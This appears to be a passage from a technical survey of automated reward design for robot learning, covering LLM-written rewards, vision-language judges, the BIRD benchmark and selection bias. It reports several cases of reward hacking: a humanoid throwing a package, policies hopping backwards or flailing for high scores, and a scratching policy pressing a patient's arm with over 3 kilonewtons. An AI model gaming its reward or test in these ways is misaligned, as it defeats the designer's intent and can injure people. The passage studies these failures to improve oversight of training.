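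*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that designs rewards for agents in a racing game from text instructions, without a fitness metric. According to the paper, giving feedback takes more human effort as the number of rewards grows, which largely defeats the purpose of an automated search. A vision-language model therefore compares and ranks the trained agents before a person gives feedback, so the person can concentrate on the most promising ones.

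The paper's point of reference is GT Sophy, an agent that outraced top human players after training on rewards written by experts. The ranking is risky because the person may never see the agents they would have chosen if the model consistently rates the wrong style of driving highest.

### Scoring each part of an instruction

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that visual feedback should also help diagnose what went wrong. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, uses GPT-5 both to write rewards and to examine the resulting behaviour.

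GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, usually five to ten. It writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks. After training, the system records three episodes of each policy. GPT-5 receives 20 frames from an episode along with the values of the reward terms, and gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with an explanation. If a subtask fails, the later ones also get 0 unless clear evidence shows they succeeded.

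The candidate with the highest average score advances to the next round. GPT-5 can then reword one subtask to clarify the intended behaviour, and it revises the reward to match.

In one example, a humanoid had to walk to a box, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. GPT-5 divided this into seven subtasks, including placing both hands on the back of the box. The trained policy leaned on the box with its torso instead. GPT-5 scored the hand placement at 0.5, with the comment that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands.

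The original reward gave credit for the average contact of the two hands, and separately for moving the box forward. The revision multiplied the forward-movement term by the contact score of the weaker hand:

$$r_{\text{forward}}^{\text{new}} = r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

If one hand is in perfect position and the other is far from the box, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0, so the robot earns nothing for moving the box forward. It still gets partial credit for bringing its hands closer, so it can learn to place them before it learns to push.

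The written explanation was important here because the average score can hide a fault. A policy that does six subtasks perfectly and scores 0.5 on the seventh averages 0.93. From that average alone, the reward would seem to need little work.

### Does visual feedback help robots follow instructions?

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four longer tasks from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid uses its whole body. They compared it with the benchmarks' own rewards and with Eureka, which they gave the same language model and computing budget.

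The researchers measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure how well the robot followed instructions, they gave another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, the instruction and five videos of each policy. GPT-4.1 rated each video four times from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a maximum of 1.

| Method | ManiSkill: follows instruction | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: follows instruction | HumanoidBench: success |
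|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, visual feedback made only a small difference on average, though the Reward Design Agent was the only method that solved the hardest task, plugging in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, visual feedback raised the instruction score by about half without improving success. In the package task, Eureka's policy threw the package to the goal. The Reward Design Agent's policies reached full success early in the search, but with an instruction score of only 0.30. Later revisions raised that score to 0.68, while Eureka's was 0.28.

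The instruction scores contain a small inconsistency. The paper's appendix describes dividing the 1-to-5 ratings by 5, which can't give a result below 0.2, but the paper reports 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. Comparisons between methods should still be valid if the researchers treated all the ratings the same way.

A more serious limitation is that no people rated the videos. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5 to reduce bias, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Visual judges can also be unreliable in other ways.

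These tasks also had a score. The prompts for both the Reward Design Agent and Eureka included the code for the benchmark's success condition and asked for a large bonus when the robot met it. The experiment therefore shows that visual feedback can add to a success test, but it is weaker evidence about tasks without one.

A further experiment on the charger and package tasks added the system's components to Eureka one at a time. Continuing from the previous round's best policy raised the instruction score from 0.31 to 0.35, and adding video analysis raised it to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks raised it only to 0.84, but increased success from 0.83 to 1.0. Video analysis affects both which reward is kept and how GPT-5 edits it, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

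The system saves human attention but still needs a lot of computing. A search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task. It also struggles when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

### Learning from failed revisions

Unlike Eureka and the Reward Design Agent, *ROOT* can return to an earlier design after a bad revision, because it keeps a record of every attempt, including rewards whose code failed.

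Three language-model roles use these records. A "proposer" compares past attempts and suggests an experiment. A "critic" has to name at least one attempt that the proposer overlooked and one weak point in the suggestion. A "strategist" then chooses which reward to revise and writes the plan. If a description of a video conflicts with the simulator's measurements, the proposer is told to trust the measurements. For example, a policy that falls after a few steps has failed even if it was described as walking well.

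The researchers tested ROOT on seven tasks in simulation, including making a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot trot, pace and canter. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the videos during the search, and three other AI models rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and leg coordination. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of five other methods.

Judging by the average ratings in the paper, the runner-up was Language to Rewards, which fills in predefined reward terms. The judges gave its trotting policy 4.61, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67, but the trot scores calculated from simulator data were 9.8% for Language to Rewards and 86.8% for ROOT. The judges evidently missed a large difference in how well the robots performed the task, so the gap between 4.14 and 3.56 is hard to interpret.

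People also compared videos for the crab, spider and canter tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT to the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. This supports the model ratings, but 51% is barely better than chance.

Removing parts of the system had a much larger effect. These are the averages for the same three tasks:

| Version | Rating out of 5 | Accuracy from simulator data |
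|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| Without records of past attempts | 2.80 | 10.7% |
| Without records or video feedback | 1.84 | 1.9% |

Both measures fell on every task when the records were removed, and fell again when video feedback was removed too. But the researchers didn't test a version with records and no video feedback, so they can't tell how much the videos add when the search keeps its records. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of the selected policies, not repeated searches, so some of the differences may be due to luck in a single search.

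The trotting policy also worked on a real Go2 without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it stepped more regularly than both the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. On average, though, the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving diagonal legs at the same time.

### Refitting a learned reward model

In language-model training, the reward often comes from a neural network fitted to human preferences between answers. As the policy changes, it may produce answers that this reward model scores inaccurately, for example by overvaluing length or emojis. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that updates the reward model during training. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and repeatedly refits a small part of the network to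 prefer the answer it scored highest in each group of answers over the one it scored lowest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. Refitting only the final scoring layer, without the policy's activations, gave 31.8%, so the activations seem to provide most of the benefit. R2M needs no new human labels, but this means nobody corrects a mistaken preference. If the reward model scores a long, empty answer above a short, useful one, refitting on that pair reinforces the error. It is also hard to see what a refit has changed, because the changes are spread across many numerical weights. With readable reward code, a person can spot a missing penalty and ask for it to be restored, as happened with Eureka's humanoid.

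## Which parts of the loop improve the trained policy?

Researchers who introduce a new reward design method usually compare it with Eureka using their own choice of tasks, language model and training settings, any of which could be the reason the new method wins. Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and four co-authors, from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, built a benchmark called BIRD that holds these choices fixed (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, October 2026). BIRD expresses each method as a set of options for the same loop, so researchers can also switch single options on and off.

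### Six methods under matched conditions

The comparison covers six published methods and 21 simulated tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from MuJoCo, four in which a robot assists a person, for example with feeding, and two in which a humanoid walks or crawls. Each search trains 40 policies over five rounds, usually for a million steps per policy. The researchers ran five or ten searches for each method on each task. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote every reward.

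Within each benchmark, every method used the same learning algorithm with the same settings. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the researchers deliberately chose a relatively weak learner, PPO with default settings. A stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

Of the six methods, Eureka, REvolve and the Reward Design Agent are already familiar. The other three each change a different part of the loop.

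RF-Agent changes how the search picks a reward to revise. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that earlier methods make poor use of past results. Their method stores every trained reward in a tree, in which a reward's children are revisions of it. To find the next reward to revise, it starts at the top and keeps moving to the child with the highest value of

$$\bar{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

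$\bar{Q}$ reflects the scores of the child and its descendants, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of visits, and $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate is most useful early on, when every score may be close to zero.

Suppose a parent has nine visits. One child has a rescaled score of 0.9 and six visits, and another has a score of 0.3 and one visit. Without $v$, their values are 1.34 and 1.37 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the search selects the child with fewer visits. RF-Agent lowers $\lambda$ as the search proceeds. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the values are 0.99 and 0.51, so the search selects the child with the higher score.

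CARD, from *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reduces the number of policies the search trains. It writes one reward per round and skips training if the new reward fails to rank stored successes above stored failures. It compares average reward per step because a successful episode often ends early and has less time to collect reward.

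This correction can hide a fault in the reward. In the earlier example of a hand hovering beside a button, pressing the button earned 100 points in about 50 steps and hovering earned 450 points in 500 steps. Per step, that is 2 points for pressing and 0.9 for hovering, so the reward passes CARD's check. But PPO maximises the total, which is higher for hovering.

R\* (unrelated to the symbol for the best reward) produces a quarter of each batch of new candidates by copying a term from one stored reward into another, without calling the language model. The language model also writes small programs that judge which of two stretches of behaviour is better. R\* then refits the numbers in each reward so that the stretches judged better receive more reward.

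### Few clear differences

REvolve was the strongest of the six methods overall, and there were few other clear differences between them. But on 20 tasks (leaving out one that every method solved), REvolve had the highest average on only two, as did RF-Agent and the Reward Design Agent. Eureka had the highest on one, and two new methods that the researchers built had the highest on the rest.

CARD trained only four policies per search and used about a tenth as many training steps as the others. It performed worse, but by less than the researchers expected from the difference in compute. Its check relies on Meta-World's success flag, so it approved every reward on MuJoCo, which has no such flag.

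The researchers changed the methods to compare them under matched conditions. Eureka wrote eight candidates per round instead of 16, and RF-Agent ran for five rounds instead of 11. REvolve normally ranks policies by people's preferences between videos, but here it used scores. It also keeps separate populations of rewards, called islands, which the researchers cut from 13 to three because eight candidates per round would have left most islands with a single member. The ranking therefore applies to these versions of the methods, which may differ from the versions their designers tuned.

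### Thirty design choices

The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD, wherever it could have an effect. They used nine tasks and ran five searches for each combination. To compare tasks with different units, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods on that task. For example, if a method averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a choice that raises the average to 0.60 has an effect of 0.5.

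A few simple choices helped consistently. The benefits of many others, including many of the researchers' own ideas, varied with the task and the method. With 30 separate 95% intervals, one or two would exclude zero even if no choice had any effect, so a single positive result among them is weak evidence.

Combining simple choices gave better results than any of the six published methods. The researchers call the two combinations ERA-U and ERA-S. ERA-U is unsupervised and ranks policies by a vision-language model's judgement of the video, while ERA-S ranks them by a score. They share four features:

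- The language model describes the intent behind a reward as well as writing the code.
- Its prompt contains four turns of the search history.
- Each new policy starts from the best policy found so far (a warm start).
- The search saves copies of the policy during training and keeps the one with the highest return under its own reward.

The last feature helps if a policy gets worse late in training, and it needs no benchmark score. But if the reward has a loophole, the feature will tend to keep the copy of the policy that best exploits it.

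Warm starts make the results harder to interpret. By the fifth round, a policy may have had five million steps of training under five different rewards, so its score is weaker evidence of how good the latest reward is. That reward may also work only for a policy that already has the basic skill. These problems don't matter to a designer who only wants a good policy, but they do to one who wants to reuse the reward with a new learner.

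### How the researchers found ERA-U

The researchers started from the Reward Design Agent and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not solved. During each search, only the vision-language model judged the policies. But the researchers used the benchmark's success rate to decide which configurations to pursue, so the design of ERA-U drew on those scores even though ERA-U runs unsupervised.

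| Configuration | Change in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Design intent in the prompt, with a verifier | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| Terms borrowed from the best rewards, with a verifier | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.28 |
| All five RF-Agent mechanisms, with a verifier | +0.10 | −0.04 to +0.22 |
| Design intent, verifier removed | +0.01 | −0.11 to +0.12 |
| ERA-U | +0.21 | +0.11 to +0.32 |

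The changes are relative to the Reward Design Agent. The verifier checked that a reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. It never rejected any of roughly 600 candidates, yet the gain almost disappeared when the researchers removed it. The verifier may have helped because the language model also saw how each reward scored the demonstrations. The intervals overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance.

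The final step to ERA-U combined three changes: keeping the best saved copy, turning off early stopping and raising the number of training runs to 40. The table can't show which of these produced the jump from 0.01 to 0.21. It does suggest that complexity added little, since using all five of RF-Agent's mechanisms did no better than borrowing terms alone.

A configuration that comes first out of 24 may have done so partly through luck or because it suits those four tasks. The researchers therefore ranked all the methods again without the four tasks, and then without all seven they had used during development. ERA-S and ERA-U still came first and second. This is good evidence that the gain extends beyond the tasks used for tuning, although the remaining 14 tasks come from the same four benchmarks. The study used only one reward-writing model, so the ranking could change with a different one.

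### One round or many?

A designer limited to 16 training runs could write 16 rewards at once, or write one and revise it 15 times. BIRD tested both options and several in between, using Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks.

On seven tasks, the arrangement made little difference. A single round seemed to do better on one of the seven, pushing an object, but the difference was within the variation between searches. On the other three tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round did worse than multiple rounds.

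The likely reason is that many of the tasks were too easy to need feedback. If each new reward has a 20% chance of solving a task, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts will solve it. If each reward has only a 2% chance, that falls to 28%, and learning from the failures can help much more.

Even on harder tasks, a large enough first round can make up for missing feedback. A single round of 80 candidates did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Shrinking or growing the rounds over time also made little difference.

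Ma and colleagues' own tests of Eureka were more favourable to iteration. Two rounds beat a single round with the same number of candidates, and detailed feedback on each reward term raised the scores. Both sets of results can be right. Many of Ma and colleagues' tasks involved complicated robot hands, so the first rewards probably had more room for improvement. They also used GPT-4, while BIRD used a much newer model whose first drafts may need less correction. The feedback test also measured something different, because it compared two searches that both ran for several rounds.

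*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran Eureka on some of its original tasks with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it improved in the early rounds and then levelled off. On a task where two hands throw and catch an object, it had a strong first round and then got sharply worse. More rounds can therefore do harm if the search keeps building on its latest result. *R^2E* (2026), which describes a search with several language-model roles, lists deciding when to stop as an open problem.

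### Better policies without the benchmark's reward

One might expect a successful search to rediscover the reference reward. To test this, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far the best reward in each round was from the reference, using a measure called EPIC. EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between them over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

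$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that agree perfectly have a distance of 0, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7.

The researchers measured the distance between the reference rewards and the rewards that four methods produced on Meta-World. It stayed at about 0.2 for Eureka, CARD and the Reward Design Agent, and at about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo system, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The language model may have learned something about the reference rewards in training, since they have been public for years, or sensible rewards for the same task may simply resemble each other.

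Over five rounds on Meta-World, the rewards' average distance from the reference rose slightly for every method. It fell significantly in only one of 40 method-task combinations and rose in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer to the reference, mainly because two of its first rewards were almost as far away as random ones. Across tasks, a reward's distance from the reference had almost no relation to its policy's score.

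This fits the theory of optimal rewards, in which a reward's quality depends only on the policy it produces. EPIC may also miss the improvements that matter most. It ignores shaping, which can make a reward much easier to learn from. The researchers also took their transitions from policies that were already competent, so they measured little about how a reward guides a policy early in training.

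### Does a diagnosis help the language model?

If extra rounds often add little, better feedback might make each one more useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose treating a poor reward as a program to debug. They worked mainly with small gridworlds in which the agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Two faults were common in reward functions that a language model wrote in one attempt. The first is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. If finishing gives 1, fifty such steps give the same total. The second is misreading the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action.

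The system first trains a policy briefly. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns the language model about possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the hints may be too weak. The language model can revise the reward up to three times before the full training run.

To see which part of this feedback mattered, Wang and colleagues removed it in stages. These are the success rates on two of the tasks:

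| Feedback | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Training figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Figures and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Figures, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list accounts for much of the gain, and it doesn't depend on what happened in training. The specific warnings seem to add something, but with ten runs per condition the difference could be due to chance.

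Wang and colleagues gave three models the general list and a full description of the interface before their first attempt at each of the two tasks. Claude Opus 5 then succeeded 91.1% and 84.2% of the time without revision, and 99.9% on both tasks with revision. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved on one task and got worse on the other. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple search that wrote two rewards, kept the better one and revised it twice was also competitive when it used the same number of model calls and training episodes.

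Automatic diagnosis can also make a good reward worse. MuJoCo's running and hopping tasks have no success flag, so the system recorded a success rate of zero alongside returns of around 2,000. This triggered a reward-hacking warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On the hopping task, the revised rewards led to a return of 525, compared with 882 from training on the task's original reward for the same total number of episodes.

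To find out when revising a reward is worthwhile, Wang and colleagues trained policies on every combination of five rewards and five random seeds. On the key-and-door task, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in results. On the hopping task, it explained only 7%, so even a much better reviser would have had little room to improve the results. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 66% to 100% for the key-and-door task and 0% to 63% for the hopping task.

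### Keeping the parts that work

A revision can fix one term of a reward and break another. Liu and colleagues' method, MLREF, is meant to prevent this by storing the terms as separate modules. In each round, the language model can add, delete or change modules, and MLREF combines a selection of them into a weighted sum. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous set of modules. It also gives the language model information about the failures so that the model can try something else.

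Each module's weight depends partly on the language model's opinion and partly on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with performance during training. Using this correlation can put too much weight on the wrong module. For example, the Shadow Hand's rotation reward stayed flat in the Eureka log as the policy improved, so its correlation with performance could have been weak even though rotation was the goal of the task. MLREF scored 11.75 on the Shadow Hand, compared with 17.11 for Eureka, but Liu and colleagues don't test whether the weights caused the difference.

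Across 17 tasks, MLREF's average was 25.2% higher than the best rival's on the group the paper calls locomotion and 6.6% higher on manipulation. It had the best result on only six tasks. Much of the locomotion gain probably comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where MLREF succeeded 99.7% of the time and RF-Agent 70.1%. The locomotion average uses the same kind of normalised score as the Eureka paper, and that score can become very large on the cabinet task.

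Removing the store of modules cut average performance on three test tasks to 73.2% of the full method's. Almost all of this loss came from stacking blocks, where the full method's results varied widely between runs. Replacing the language model with the older GPT-4o reduced the average to 40.9%, a larger loss than removing any part of the method caused. This supports the idea that Eureka and BIRD reached different conclusions partly because they used different models.

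Liu and colleagues also noticed that the reduced versions often chose rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test, which they describe as a tendency to overfit. Some of this drop may be a statistical effect that occurs in any search that keeps the highest score.

### How luck can look like progress

Suppose a search trains 40 policies that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and tests each one on ten episodes. The standard deviation of a single test result is

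$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.158$$

The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.16 standard deviations above the average. The best policy will therefore appear to succeed about 84% of the time, since $0.5 + 2.16 \times 0.158 \approx 0.84$. (The exact calculation, which allows for the fact that a policy can only score in tenths, gives 0.83.)

The same effect can make a search seem to improve with every round. With eight policies per round, the best score so far would average about 0.73 after one round and 0.84 after five, even if no reward were better than the first. A rising best score is therefore not evidence that feedback works. BIRD's comparison of one round with many avoids this problem because every arrangement gets the same number of candidates.

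Selection is still useful when the policies' true success rates differ. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same average of 0.50. The winner would then score about 0.90 on its ten episodes but have a true success rate of about 0.62. Its true advantage over the average policy would be about 0.12, rather than the measured 0.40.

Testing the winner on new episodes removes the bias. With 100 new episodes, the measured rate for a policy with a true rate of 0.5 has a standard deviation of only 0.05. This gives a fair estimate for that policy, but the policy may have come from a lucky training run. To judge the reward, the designer has to train new policies on it from different random seeds, as Ma and colleagues did for Eureka's final rewards.

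## Does a higher score mean the intended behaviour?

Testing on new episodes and new training runs shows whether a reward reliably leads to a high score, but not whether the score measures what the designer wanted. A reward design loop can correct a faulty training reward only if the fault lowers the fitness score or the judge detects it.

### Reward hacking in the outer loop

In ordinary reward hacking, a policy exploits the reward it trains on. A search over rewards can also find rewards whose policies exploit the fitness. For example, Eureka's humanoid passed the delivery test by throwing the package. The designer still has to specify the task perfectly, but in the fitness rather than the reward. That is often easier, since the fitness doesn't have to guide learning, but it can be just as incomplete.

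Lee and colleagues replace the fitness in the reward design problem with a score $S(\pi, I)$ for how well the policy $\pi$ follows the instruction $I$. They treat $S$ as given, but in practice their search maximises a vision-language model's ratings, so it can exploit any mistakes in those ratings.

Selection makes a hidden fault worse if the fault raises the score. Suppose a search trains 40 policies whose scores and roughness are both normally distributed, with a correlation of $\rho$. The highest-scoring policy will be about $2.16\rho$ standard deviations rougher than the average one. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is about 1.1 standard deviations, or about 1.5 if the search trains 400 policies. If roughness has no relation to the score, selection leaves it unchanged on average.

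### How people rated the policies

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small rating study to see how closely scores match people's judgements. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of policies from the methods they were comparing, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected) on separate five-point scales, except on the MuJoCo tasks, where they rated only completion.

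The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares how the ratings and scores order the clips rather than their values. Assistax is the set of tasks in which a robot arm assists a person.

| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
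| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgements were more favourable than the scores. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgements were less favourable than the scores, because they didn't accept the movements as walking or crawling. The score is therefore probably the better guide for many of the Assistax clips, and the raters' judgement is probably better for the HumanoidBench clips.

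The exact figures are uncertain. The Assistax interval is wide enough to overlap the Meta-World interval. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, so its interval reflects variation between clips but not between tasks, and is probably too narrow. Most of its ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, and this lack of variation makes a correlation harder to detect. Both raters knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people are.

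The two raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, but they had only 24 and 17 clips in common. Of the 75 clips in which the raters considered the task largely or fully complete, 11 (15%) still got a low rating for naturalness.

### High scores for strange behaviour

The clearest failures came from the walking and crawling tasks. The score for these tasks was the benchmark's reference reward as a fraction of the return that counts as success. Nine of the 67 policies scored above 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The policies flailed their limbs frantically. Raters disagreed little about naturalness. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

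Training might simply have found a few odd policies, so the researchers also scripted two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies.

The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second, and low effort. None of these requires the robot to face forwards or take steps, so backward hopping could score well. The rocking policy is more surprising. Presumably the speed term is still above zero when the robot is going nowhere.

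In the main comparison of methods, the researchers reported average forward speed as the score for walking instead. That score would reveal the rocking policy, whose average speed is close to zero, but not the backward hopping.

In a more worrying failure on Assistax, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. For comparison, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, sets its limit for unintended contact at the onset of pain, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

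The benchmark's reference reward includes terms for force, and its score counts the steps on which the tool is at its target and the force meets a condition. But an episode has 1,000 steps, so a dangerous force on a single step might lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. A limit on the peak force would catch such a step.

### Can a vision-language model judge good policies?

Because unsupervised search relies on a model's ratings, the researchers also compared completion ratings by Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark scores. The model's ratings were about as close to the scores as the human ratings for low-scoring policies, and slightly closer for intermediate ones. For high-scoring policies, the average difference between the model's ratings and the scores rose to about 0.42, while the average difference for human ratings stayed near 0.23.

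Most of these errors must be underestimates. A policy with a score of 0.9 can be overrated by at most 0.1, so an average difference of 0.42 is possible only if the model rates many good policies far too low.

This can weaken a search just as it starts to succeed. Suppose the judge has to choose between policies with true scores of 0.8 and 0.9. If its errors were random and normally distributed, it would choose the better policy only about 55% of the time with an average error of 0.42, and about 60% of the time with an average error of 0.23. Later rounds would then select partly at random, which the researchers suggest could limit how good the policies become.

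However, the average difference alone doesn't prove this. A judge that rated every good policy 0.42 too low would still rank them perfectly. Selection depends on how much the errors vary from one policy to another, and the reported averages don't separate this variation from a constant bias. ERA-U still came second overall with the same judge, so the ratings were useful enough to guide a search.

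Rating each policy several times and averaging the ratings would reduce random errors, but it would not help with something the judge never sees, such as the force on the patient's arm.

### Different causes need different remedies

A high score can go with unwanted behaviour for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy | What would not help |
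|---|---|---|---|
| The fitness is wrong | Hopping backwards earns a high walking score | Change the score | Measuring the same score more accurately |
| The judge can't see what matters | Video doesn't show how hard the arm presses | Provide force readings or a better camera view | Writing a more detailed instruction |
| The instruction leaves the manner open | "Press the button" doesn't forbid hammering the table | Ask the designer how the robot should do it | Adding more sensor data |

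The low agreement about naturalness suggests that general knowledge of how people like robots to move can't always fix the last cause. If two people who worked on the same paper expect different things, the loop needs a way to find out what the particular designer expects.

A held-out measure, which the search never uses, can show that the fitness is wrong. Assistax also has a reward based on human preferences, and the scratching policy did badly on it. But if the designer starts choosing rewards by the held-out measure, it becomes part of the fitness and policies can exploit it too, so the designer needs another held-out measure. The designer can also script a few absurd policies before the search begins and check that they score badly, which takes little work.

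Force and speed data would help a judge that otherwise gets only video. ERA-U already gives its judge some of the simulator's state, but no method, including ERA-U, consistently produced successful and natural behaviour on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The choice of data probably matters. The judge gets 20 frames from each episode, or one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. Readings taken only at those moments could easily miss a brief spike in force, so the judge should also get the episode's maximum force.

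Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. While preparing the study, the researchers found clips that the model had rated even though the camera angle hid the important part of the task. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. But people can't see force or contact in a video any better than a model can, as the generous Assistax ratings show.

Human ratings given with low confidence differed from the benchmark score by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.32 for medium confidence and 0.19 for high confidence. These differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that a designer without time to review every clip should check the medium-confidence ratings as well as the low-confidence ones.

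Applying the worst-case planning of inverse reward design to the final reward protects against new situations, such as unexpected lava, but does little against a fault that the loop has already accepted. If the search selected a reward because the policy trained on it hopped backwards at a good speed, inverse reward design would treat the backward hopping as evidence of what the designer wanted.

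### What if an agent optimises a fixed reward extremely well?

The policies in these experiments were fairly weak and made their mistakes in simulation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when a highly capable agent optimises an imperfect reward in a complex environment. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome. An outcome can be a whole sequence of observations, so this includes many rewards that depend on history.

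In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes each policy can produce and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline, $V_0$, is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy will probably do nothing useful, but it won't do much harm either. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The lower baseline, $\overline{V}$, is the average value when an agent skilfully optimises an arbitrary reward, with standard deviation $\overline{\sigma}$. This agent could do much worse because it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

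The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward $r^*$ that a safe proxy $\hat{r}$ must contain:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The first factor involves $p$, the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible, the designer has to identify roughly 1,000 safe outcomes to be reasonably sure the agent can reach one of them. The second factor measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer and so harder to identify.

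For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2 = 0.001$, the second factor is about 4 bits. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, a safe proxy then needs at least 4,000 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text. If $p$ is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two videos provides at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. Nobody knows the right values for a real task, so the theorem doesn't show how much information a designer would need in practice.

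### How much depends on the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because a single sentence such as "Never press on the patient with more than a certain force" rules out an enormous number of outcomes.

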